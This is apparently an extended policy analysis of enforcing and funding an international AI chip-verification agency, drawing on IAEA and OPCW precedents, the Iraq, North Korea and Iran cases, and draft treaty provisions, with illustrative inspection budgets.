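After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm and kept trade sanctions in force while inspectors destroyed what remained of its weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed them for years. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Scher and colleagues cite that campaign as a precedent for using force when a state defies inspectors. But it also halted inspections under the Council's disarmament mandate until November 2002. The returning inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by March 2003, when an American-led coalition invaded. The coalition's own search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

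**North Korea.** In 1992 IAEA measurements suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. On 9 February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, and on 11 May the Council passed a resolution that only called on it to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

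**Iran.** The Board first reported Iran to the Council in 2006. Over the next four years the Council passed resolutions ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium and cooperate with the IAEA, and it added sanctions when Iran refused. Iran did not comply with most of their requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). It accepted limits only in a negotiated deal in 2015, which suspended the sanctions. The sanctions came back into force in 2025.

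On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (The Express Tribune, 2026), and the United States followed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month. It denies any non-compliance and blames the attacks for the loss of access, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

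The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining, and Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool", according to Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). About a week later, Russia and China vetoed an American-backed Council resolution that would have set up a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). They had no veto on the Board, where each had one vote among 35.

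Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by late November 2026. Iran told the IAEA that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The Bushehr power plant, which the strikes did not damage, is the only facility inspectors have visited since June 2025. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

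The missing material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. By the IAEA's own measure, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form might be enough for a bomb:

440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to for about 17 months. They also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about in June 2025, and which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Even if Iran reopened everything tomorrow, they could not easily recover what they have lost. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that Iran may have moved centrifuges to an undeclared site, according to Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026).

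None of the three states was a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States and China are, so each could veto any resolution against itself, and together they have received about 82 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* supports "generic" resolutions, which the Council would adopt before any case arose and which would not affect states that kept their promises. One version would automatically give inspectors wider access after a finding of non-compliance. The permanent members might accept this more readily before anyone knew which country it would affect, but none of them is likely to give up its veto over action against itself.

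### What the AI drafts add

MIRI's drafts give the agency several powers that the IAEA lacks. Some of them don't require anyone to prove a breach.

**Verified shutdown** is the most useful of these. An owner ordered to switch off unverifiable chips or pause a training run must comply before contesting the order, whereas under the nuclear system a suspect plant can keep running while diplomats argue. The shutdown rule appears in an article about declared sites, which leaves a gap for undeclared ones. Negotiators could extend the rule to any building that inspectors enter on a challenge inspection.

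The coalition draft's remote off switch would do little against the United States or China, since each could presumably stop the council from disabling its chips. Armed forces would also worry that an enemy could steal the codes.

**Denial of new chips** would put pressure on a state more slowly. The ISIA draft already makes the risk that a buyer will quit the treaty a factor in judging sales of chipmaking equipment, and the council could stop all chip sales to a member that broke the rules, as it would for non-members. The state could still do a training run on chips it already had, but its share of the world's AI compute would soon shrink. The world's stock probably about doubled in the first nine months of 2026, so a country cut off in January would have lost half its share by October. The penalty would be milder if the treaty capped chip production or if the state had its own chip industry,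 as China does.

The ISIA draft rightly omits **expulsion**, because a state outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors. Expelling a cheat would free it from inspections, as North Korea wanted in 2003. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids expulsion, so in 2021 its members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, which left Syria's obligations in place. Under the ISIA draft, a member could still withdraw with a year's notice. If it ignored its duty to give up its chips during that year, it could complete three 100-day training runs before its withdrawal took effect.

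**Force** appears in Article XII of both drafts as "Protective Actions". These include seizing chips, bombing data centres and sabotage by hacking. A state must normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it can skip them in an emergency. As soon as security allows, it must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not seize territory or try to change the government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

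The article has weaknesses that matter even to someone who accepts its purpose. Any member can act on its own judgement that the evidence is "credible", and the council reviews the action only afterwards. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI development that breaks the training limits without the agency's permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Together, these clauses could let a state claim the right to bomb a company that was secretly training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which came out in 2024. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge that.

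The article also covers countries that never joined, and a treaty can't remove their right to defend themselves. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how far this right extends to attacks that haven't happened yet. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

### Weeks of diplomacy against a 100-day training run

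Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking. The table compares those deadlines with the chemical weapons rules and the two slower nuclear cases. The ISIA figure includes a day for the council to vote, which is an assumption.

| Sequence | Time |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: notice of a challenge inspection to entry | up to 5 days |
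| ISIA draft: question, explanation, vote and entry | about 7 days |
| North Korea, 1993: request to inspect to first Security Council resolution | 91 days |
| Iran, 2025–26: finding of non-compliance to referral | 454 days |

If the agency noticed a 100-day training run at a random moment, it would on average have 50 days left, which is ample time for an inspection. It would not be enough if the response took as long as the Security Council's response to North Korea, which took 91 days and produced only a request.

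How much time the agency has depends heavily on the treaty's limit. At half their rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, the 1,200 H100s in the warehouse would do about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP an hour:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per hour ≈ 234 hours, or about 10 days

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per hour ≈ 234,000 hours, or about 27 years

Under MIRI's limit, if the run started on the day the agency asked its first question, inspectors following the full seven-day procedure would arrive three days before it ended. If the run started a week earlier, they would arrive too late. A government could save five days by asking for a challenge inspection immediately. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a warehouse of this size would hardly be urgent.

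The owner of a declared site with 120,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours, before a complaint procedure had even begun, but would need about 100 days to reach 10²⁷. No procedure that begins with a complaint can enforce a low limit at a large site. Enforcing one would take continuous monitoring or hardware that physically can't do the forbidden work.

Scher and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of "breakout time", the time a state needs to develop a dangerous system once it decides to defy the agreement. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, because the state would first have to rebuild the industry. They decide against this because it would also end the chips' useful work, and they are optimistic that verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough. That optimism is hard to reconcile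 with the Iranian and North Korean timetables, though it is more plausible if the chips are switched off as soon as a dispute starts.

A temporary shutdown order could do this. Suppose the agency could have any disputed site switched off for 14 days, with seals and a power meter to confirm it, and paid the owner if inspectors found nothing wrong. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, a mistake at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost:

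100,000 × 24 × 14 × $2 ≈ $67 million

The 1,200-chip warehouse would cost about $800,000. These sums are large for an inspection agency but small compared with a war or a broken treaty. A government could still ignore the order, but within days it would be openly defying the agency, and other states would know without waiting for a finding.

### False accusations and escalation

Rivals could use these procedures to harass each other. A government might demand inspections of a competitor's best laboratories to disrupt them or look around. It could also use up the year's 20 challenge inspections on weak tips, leaving none for a real suspicion. The ISIA draft's majority vote offers some protection, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule makes weak requests harder to stop. It would be fairer to combine that rule with a penalty for abuse. For example, a government could lose the right to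 request inspections for a year if the council judged several of its requests frivolous.

A more serious objection is that inspections can help an attacker, and Iran's experience supports it. Iran has told the IAEA that information about its nuclear programme must stay confidential, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for such information. A chip register would list the address of every large cluster in the world, and under Article XII it could also serve as a list of targets. The register would reveal little about the largest data centres, because their locations are already public. But owners of military clusters and smaller sites might hide them for fear of attack, even if they had no intention of breaking the treaty.

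Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They include it because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance, especially against a leader who wrongly believes that superintelligence would be beneficial. They also argue that force is less likely to be misused if the agreement states the conditions for using it than if it leaves them out. These arguments are reasonable for small states. Between nuclear powers, a threat to bomb data centres is either not believable or extremely dangerous. The evidence used to justify an attack might also be a power reading and a disputed photograph.

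The bombing of Iran also damaged the inspection system it was supposed to back up. It destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium. A strike on a data centre might work better, because chips need power and cooling and are easier to destroy than a container of uranium. But inspectors could not count the chips in the rubble, or tell whether someone had copied the model's weights to another country beforehand.

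A simpler response for the United States or China would be to stop complying if the other breached the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a two-country agreement allows the other side to suspend it. Either country could restart large training runs within days if its chips were still installed, so this threat would be much more believable than the threat of an air strike. It would deter a government that wanted the other side to stay within the limits, but not one that expected to win the race once the limits were gone.

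## How existing inspection bodies are funded

A verification agency has to pay its inspectors, analysts and laboratories every year, even when nobody breaks the treaty. Governments already jointly fund three such bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The staff and inspector numbers in the table are approximate.

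| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Inspectors | Work in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA as a whole | €442.1 million (2026 regular budget) | 2,500 | All in the safeguards department | Inspections, safety reviews and aid projects |
| IAEA safeguards department | €171.4 million (2026, part of the figure above) | 800 to 900 | A few hundred | Over 3,000 verification activities (2024) |
| OPCW | €83 million (2026) | 500 | More than 100 | 210 industry inspections (planned for 2026) |
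| CTBTO | About $130 million (early 2020s) | 300 | None on permanent duty | More than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories |

Besides inspecting, the IAEA writes safety standards and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Safeguards take 39 percent of its operating budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The agency planned €759 million of work for 2026, but €187.6 million of that depended on donations it had not yet secured.

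The CTBTO has no permanent inspectors because on-site inspections can't begin until the test-ban treaty takes effect, but the states that signed the treaty have been paying for the CTBTO's sensors since the 1990s. Governments could likewise start paying for a chip register before every country has ratified an AI treaty.

### What an inspection costs

In 2024 the IAEA carried out its 3,000 activities at over 1,300 places. Its inspectors have spent roughly 13,000 to 14,000 days a year in the field in recent years, including travel. Dividing the safeguards budget by these figures gives three average costs:

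€171.4 million ÷ 1,300 places ≈ €132,000 per place

€171.4 million ÷ 3,000 activities ≈ €57,000 per activity

€171.4 million ÷ 13,500 days ≈ €12,700 per day in the field

These averages are rough because they divide a 2026 budget by earlier workloads. Many of the 1,300 places also hold only small amounts of nuclear material. Dividing the budget among only the roughly 700 full-scale facilities would give about €245,000 each. The work also varies between facilities, with a large reprocessing plant taking far more than a research reactor.

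A day in the field costs so much because most of the safeguards budget pays for work done elsewhere. The three divisions that carry out inspections, each responsible for a group of countries, receive only 40 percent.

| Safeguards spending, 2026 | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The three inspection divisions | 68.6 | 40% |
| Cameras, seals, detectors and other instruments | 25.0 | 15% |
| Computer systems | 18.2 | 11% |
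| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 11% |
| Analysis of state reports, satellite images and other information | 14.4 | 8% |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 7% |
| Planning and inspection methods | 9.5 | 6% |
| Other verification and special projects | 5.1 | 3% |

A day in the field costs about €5,100 if only the inspection divisions are counted. Multiplying the number of inspectors by their salaries would therefore leave out more than half the cost of a new inspectorate.

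The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (2026) puts the number of IAEA inspectors at "some 800". The figure probably covers most of the safeguards department, including its analysts and technicians, because 800 inspectors would each spend only about 17 days a year in the field.

### Who pays and who decides

The IAEA plans its work two years at a time but adopts a budget every year. According to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, the agency's staff draft the budget, a committee of member states negotiates over it, and the Board agrees on a version in June. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, then approves it. Members argue most about how to divide the money between technical help and the agency's safety and safeguards work. A chip agency with no aid programme would avoid that argument, but it would offer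 poorer members less in return for their dues.

Each member must pay a contribution assessed on a scale that follows the UN's, within 30 days of receiving the bill. The OPCW's treaty also requires it to use the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's Executive Council considers the draft budget and the full conference adopts it. The ISIA draft copies this arrangement.

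Countries with little to inspect can be reluctant to fund inspections. When the NPT took effect, dozens of developing countries faced paying part of the cost of inspecting other countries' reactors. In 1971 the IAEA's members gave them partial relief on safeguards costs, known as "shielding", and richer members paid the difference. The agency began phasing this out in 2006, over periods of 7 to 25 years depending on a country's income, but it still divided its 2026 safeguards bill between shielded and unshielded members.

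The IAEA rarely charges countries for inspecting them. For 2026, it expected to recover only €1.5 million under particular safeguards agreements, less than 1 percent of the cost of safeguards. If it billed each country for its own inspections, a government could save money by arguing for fewer of them.

Voluntary contributions cover much of what the regular budget does not. Since 1977 governments have run support programmes that give the safeguards department money, equipment and experts. There are now 24, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Donors who give money usually specify what the agency may spend it on.

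Mayhew and Kirsten say the regular budget must pay for inspections, while gifts can pay for research, training and new technology. Otherwise a rich government could pay for more inspectors in a rival's country than in a friend's, and the inspected state would have an easy excuse to dismiss the findings. The rule gives only partial protection, because a donor can still choose which instruments the agency develops. The Korea Times column warns that gifts can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities.

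Activities that start with voluntary funding also tend to keep relying on it. In 2002 the IAEA set up a voluntary fund for nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from thieves and terrorists. Some members expected assessed contributions to replace the donations eventually, but members never reached a consensus on this. In the 2026 budget, nuclear security receives €7.3 million in regular funding and needs another €43 million from donors. The donors' share is about 85 percent of the total, compared with 23 percent for verification.

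### Four decades of frozen budgets

Since the 1980s, the IAEA's largest contributors have pressed for "zero real growth", meaning the budget rises only with inflation. The Korea Times traces the policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of mostly Western governments that wanted to restrain spending across the UN system. The group later moved towards "zero nominal growth", under which the budget doesn't rise, so inflation reduces what it can buy.

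The 2026 verification budget is about 31 percent higher than the 2014 budget of €131 million, but consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly as much. Over a similar period the IAEA gained 20 members, and it now has more nuclear material and more facilities to monitor than ever before.

Members don't always cover inflation in full either. When prices jumped in 2022, the agency calculated that it needed an 11.6 percent increase for 2023 to stand still, and its members approved 6.6 percent. For 2026 and 2027 it asked for 3.8 percent a year and got nothing:

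2026: €442.1 million × 0.038 ≈ €16.8 million

2027: €442.1 million × (1.038² − 1) ≈ €34.2 million

The two amounts add up to €51 million, the reduction the IAEA reports for the two years. The agency had found €4.4 million of savings for the same period, less than a tenth of the reduction. In May, the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, complained that the draft 2027 budget again left out the inflation adjustment in the agreed method.

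Salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of the IAEA's operating budget and travel only 4 percent, so the agency can't save much without cutting staff costs. It spent 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025, according to the EU. It has also set aside nothing for its retired staff's health insurance, a liability of €409 million at the end of 2023, nearly a year's regular budget.

A frozen budget also limits how inspectors plan. By mid-2025 the IAEA had written or updated inspection plans for 45 countries under a new method that directs more effort to the quickest routes to a bomb. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) notes that these plans had to fit within the department's existing resources. For almost all the countries, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. That could be good management, since better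 targeting and remote cameras can replace some visits. But an agency that can't increase its total effort has to cut inspections in one country to add them in another.

The OPCW used to inspect 241 chemical plants and other industrial sites a year, but its 2026 budget provides for 210, a cut of 13 percent. India (2025) urged the organisation to return to 241 in 2027, and argued separately that the OPCW could have afforded the full number in 2026 without a larger budget.

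The IAEA has turned increasingly to donors. Planned work that its regular budget doesn't cover grew from €101.8 million in 2018 to €187.6 million in 2026. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, published by the IAEA's safeguards department in January 2026, lists what the department needs from outside, with 17 top priorities. Some are new projects, such as methods for inspecting small reactors and a way to track casks of nuclear material without an inspector present. Others are closer to ordinary upkeep, such as replacing laboratory instruments on time and being able to recover from a massive cyberattack.

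The department is also exploring a fund that could accept money, services or equipment from private companies for innovation projects. A nuclear company could then help fund the body that inspects its plants. A chip agency that took gifts from Nvidia or Microsoft would have the same conflict of interest.

The IAEA's budget documents are evidence that the agency now depends on donors to keep up with the plants it already has to inspect. They are weaker evidence of how urgent its funding needs are, because a list of needs is a request for money and whoever writes it has every reason to stress urgency. Nobody has shown that the IAEA missed a diversion because its budget was too small.

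Inspection bodies can't quickly replace experienced staff, even with more money. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that about half of the IAEA's senior inspectors and safeguards managers would retire within five years.

### Pricing a new task: the 2015 Iran deal

The July 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme gave the IAEA a large new job at short notice. By late August the agency had told its Board that the work would cost €9.2 million a year. It was already spending about €800,000 a month to monitor an interim deal, and the donations that paid for that monitoring were due to run out in September. Monitoring under the July agreement began in January 2016.

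The GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) reported that the IAEA needed about $10 million a year for 15 years, on top of its existing safeguards budget, to verify the agreement. The agency would rely on donations in 2016 and then ask its members to move inspectors' pay and some other costs into the regular budget. In this case, donors did pay for inspections at first, because the regular budget couldn't change fast enough.

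The agency also planned to transfer 18 experienced inspectors to its Iran office from other parts of the department, then hire and train more. The GAO listed fitting the work into the regular budget and managing staff among the main challenges. New inspectors need training before they can work alone, so the other offices had fewer experienced inspectors for a while.

Ten years later the price had hardly changed. In its report of late August 2025, the IAEA put the cost at €10.4 million a year:

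€10.4 million − €4.6 million in gifts = €5.8 million from the regular budget

The extra monitoring of Iran cost the equivalent of about 6 percent of the IAEA's whole safeguards budget, on top of the country's ordinary inspections. The original cost estimate rose only 13 percent in a decade. That is encouraging for anyone estimating the cost of a new inspectorate, although Iran had only a few large sites and the IAEA had inspected there for decades.

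The funding was less certain than the cost estimate, because donors still covered 44 percent of the cost and their pledges would last only until the end of January 2026, five months away. A government deciding whether to accept 15 years of limits would have good reason to want the money for monitoring the other side committed for longer than five months.

### Late payment in 2026

An agency cannot spend its approved budget until its members pay. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency was still operating in November.

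The column in The Korea Times blames the United States and China, which owe 45 percent of the budget between them and increasingly pay late. Its writers, John Carlson and John Tilemann, call the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's work. Tilemann was chief of staff to two former heads of the IAEA, so he is hardly a neutral observer, but the arithmetic supports the concern. Members' assessed contributions for 2026 come to €439 million:

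€439 million × 0.45 ≈ €198 million

If both countries withheld a year's dues, the IAEA would lose more than its entire safeguards budget. Neither would lose its vote, because that penalty applies only to members more than two years behind. Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has deterred long defaults so far. It does much less to stop members from paying nine months late, which can still force the agency to postpone or cancel work. Members were already behind at the end of 2021, when they owed €81 million to the regular budget, about a fifth of that year's total.

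The OPCW's shortage is worse relative to its size. On 23 November 2026, its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that it was missing a quarter of its budget, or about €21 million. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), most of the gap arose because the United States had not paid its full contribution for the year. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The organisation may also have to suspend its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

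Washington seems to be withholding money as a matter of policy. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted in October that two non-proliferation agencies faced limits on American funding even though the State Department had said both directly advance US national security. Later that month Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, wrote that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The United States has accused both Russia and Syria of using such weapons, so even a government that wants inspections may not pay for them on time.

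A reserve would give an agency time to collect what its members owe. The IAEA has a working capital fund for this purpose, and its staff have been preparing a proposal to raise it to "a more adequate level". To cover a full year of unpaid American and Chinese dues, the reserve would need about €198 million. The United States and China, which pay late, would be among the members that have to contribute to it.

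## What a chip-tracking agency would cost and who could pay

Members would have to agree on a budget, but very few people have estimated how much a chip-tracking agency would need. MIRI's ISIA draft sets out who would pay but gives no amount. The most detailed figures come from researchers who want the United States to enforce its export controls better. Enforcing export controls also takes a register and inspections, but it doesn't require a rival government to trust the results.

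### The published estimates

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gives the fullest breakdown. American officials would keep a register of exported chips, choose some at random every two weeks, and have the owners post them to one of 30 US commercial offices abroad. Each office would need one extra employee, and three more would work centrally:

33 staff × $300,000 = $9.9 million a year

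Replacement chips would add $800,000 a year and inspection equipment $120,000. Each check would cost $200, bringing the total to about $11 million for 500 checks a year and $12 million for 5,000. With 500 checks a year, officials would have a 90 percent chance of noticing within six months that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million. Under a treaty with MIRI's limit, they would have to notice the loss of 120 chips.

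Grunewald proposes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers hire private auditors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would accredit and supervise them with a team of 6 to 14 officials. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $3,000 an inspection. Covering the world's roughly 12 million AI chips at the end of 2025 would take about 10,000 inspections and cost about $30 million a year.

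Remote location checks are cheaper still. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers that time the chips' replies would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That range matches the figures Transformer reports, 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate can't include a server network of the size Transformer describes.

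The US Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that federal spending under the bill would total $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Chipmakers would presumably pay for most of the tracking technology.

The closest estimates for a treaty come from two 2023 papers that use the IAEA as a benchmark instead of giving a sum. Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggests that a bureaucracy about the size of the IAEA could monitor training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes from rough calculations that inspections would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's, and might cost no more than the IAEA's. Inspectors would examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, compared with about 165,000 seals and nuclear items for the IAEA. On pessimistic assumptions,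 interruptions from inspections would cost data centres about 0.006 percent of world output, compared with an estimated 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections.

Baker assumed that a serious breach would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Applying the earlier formula for random samples to all 12 million chips shows how much depends on that. For a 90 percent chance of detection, with a new round of checks every 100 days, inspectors would need:

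Ban at 10²⁷ FLOP (120,000 chips missing): about 840 checks a year

Ban at 10²⁴ FLOP (120 chips missing): about 840,000 checks a year

At CNAS's $200 a check, 840 checks a year would cost $168,000 and 840,000 would cost $168 million. Mailing chips to an office would also be impractical at the larger number. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that the operator replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Checking 840,000 chips would mean removing 7 percent of the world's stock every year, about 15 times the share that operator replaced.

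### An illustrative budget for two limits

The illustrative budget below covers an agency that keeps a register and counts chips at declared sites, under either a high limit of 10²⁷ FLOP or a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the high limit, inspectors visit data centres above 10 MW, which can hold about 10,000 H100s. Under the low limit, they visit every data centre above 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100s.

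The site counts come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), which estimated that the world had 140 data centres above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. Adding the uncertainty ranges for the two groups gives 335 to 1,325 sites. The paper estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW in all. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many smaller company-owned sites and sites in China, and companies have built a great deal since. But many data centres contain no AI chips, and the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 2023 counts in July 2026.

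The budget assumes 1,000 sites under the high limit and 10,000 under the low one. Three inspectors visit each site four times a year for three days:

1,000 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 3 days = 36,000 inspector-days

10,000 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 3 days = 360,000 inspector-days

Each inspector would cost $350,000 a year, including overheads. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, uses that figure for technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. If inspectors spend 100 days a year in the field, each field day would cost $3,500, or $4,000 with travel. The IAEA's inspection divisions spend about €5,100 per field day.

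Equipment costs $20,000 a year per site, close to the IAEA's average. Headquarters, which includes managers, planners and satellite analysts, adds a third to all the other costs, roughly the same proportion as in the IAEA's safeguards department. The amounts for the register and the laboratory are guesses, based on what the IAEA spends on computer systems and laboratory analysis.

| Yearly cost in $ million | High limit, 1,000 sites | Low limit, 10,000 sites |
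|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 144 | 1,440 |
| Cameras, seals and meters | 20 | 200 |
| Register and computer systems | 20 | 40 |
| Laboratory | 10 | 20 |
| Headquarters | 65 | 567 |
| Total | 259 | 2,267 |
| Number of inspectors | 360 | 3,600 |

Under the high limit, the agency would make 4,000 visits a year at an average total cost of $65,000 each. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities at €57,000 each, so Shavit's comparison looks about right for a limit of this kind. Under the low limit, the agency would need more inspectors than the IAEA has employees in total.

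The high-limit budget may cover too few sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could split a large training run among many small or medium-sized sites, so inspectors might have to visit relatively small data centres too. Nobody has a good count of those. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are above 1 MW.

Neither budget includes the cost of searching for undeclared chips. Parshall estimates how many random visits inspectors would have to make in the United States to find at least one site in a secret training network within two years. In his worst case for the inspectors, the operators hide small groups of chips behind the electricity meters of much larger businesses. The last column assumes that two inspectors spend a day on each visit.

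| Size of the secret training run | Visits a year for a 95% chance | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 800 | $6 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 6,700 | $54 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 40,000 | $320 million |

Smaller runs are harder to find because their chips can be hidden in fewer places. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit a building that contains them. Parshall gives no figures for a run as small as 10²⁴ FLOP.

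How high the chance of detection should be depends on the cheat's motives. A rational government would cheat only if the chance of being caught were below:

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a potential violator valued a successful secret run at 19 times the penalty, inspectors would need a 95 percent chance of catching the run. Raising that chance to 99 percent at a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 visits, a third more than for 95 percent. Increasing the chance of detection would therefore cost much less than lowering the compute limit.

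Checking how the chips are being used would also cost extra. Two resident inspectors at each of 1,000 large sites would add 2,000 posts and $700 million a year, nearly three times the high-limit budget.

### Which assumptions matter most

The total depends most on the number of sites, which the treaty's limit largely determines. Each row below changes one assumption in the low-limit budget of $2.27 billion.

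| Change | New yearly total |
|---|---|
| 30,000 sites instead of 10,000 | $6.6 billion |
| Inspectors spend 50 days a year in the field instead of 100 | $3.9 billion |
| The register and laboratory cost twice as much | $2.3 billion |
| One visit a year instead of four | $830 million |
| Two inspectors for one day per visit | $770 million |
| $3,000 a visit, as Grunewald estimates for auditors | $510 million |

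Three inspectors for three days is more than necessary for a container with 120 chips. CNAS allows less than ten minutes to examine each chip, so two inspectors could check all 120 in about ten hours each. With visits this short, covering 30,000 sites would cost $2.2 billion, slightly less than the original budget for 10,000.

Grunewald's $3,000 figure is probably too low for inspections under a treaty. A local auditor looking for smuggled chips can count the servers and examine a few of them, but treaty inspectors would often have to fly in with their own equipment and allow for the possibility that the government had prepared for their visit.

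Cost is also a good reason to inspect only the largest clusters, as Belfield proposes, if the treaty's limit is high enough to exclude small sites.

### Remote monitoring and fewer sites

If remote monitoring let inspectors visit each site once a year instead of four times, the high-limit budget would fall from $259 million to $158 million and the low-limit budget from $2.27 billion to $1.1 billion. This assumes that equipment would cost $40,000 per site and the location servers $12.5 million.

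The agency could make that saving only if it trusted the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video inspections as less effective than visits, partly because AI can now generate fake live video of a data centre. They suggest using cameras that prove their identity cryptographically and placing each within view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would be filmed. They would have the agency start with location checks and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

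Gathering chips into fewer buildings would save more. If owners moved the chips from 10,000 sites into 1,000, the agency could make the same number of visits as under the high limit. Its inspectors would still need to check 840,000 chips a year to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would have time:

840,000 checks × 10 minutes = 140,000 hours, or 17,500 eight-hour days

That is about half of the 36,000 inspector-days in the high-limit budget, so gathering the chips could save the agency about $2 billion a year. Much of the cost would fall instead on owners, who would have to move their machines and pay for space in someone else's building. The agency would still have to look for owners who kept their chips where they were.

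### Comparison with AI investment and national budgets

An H100 cost about $31,000 in mid-2025. At that price, the 12 million AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 would have been worth about $375 billion. The high-limit agency would cost 0.07 percent of that each year, and the low-limit agency 0.6 percent. The money needed to buy the chips for a single data centre with 100,000 H100s would fund the high-limit agency for 12 years.

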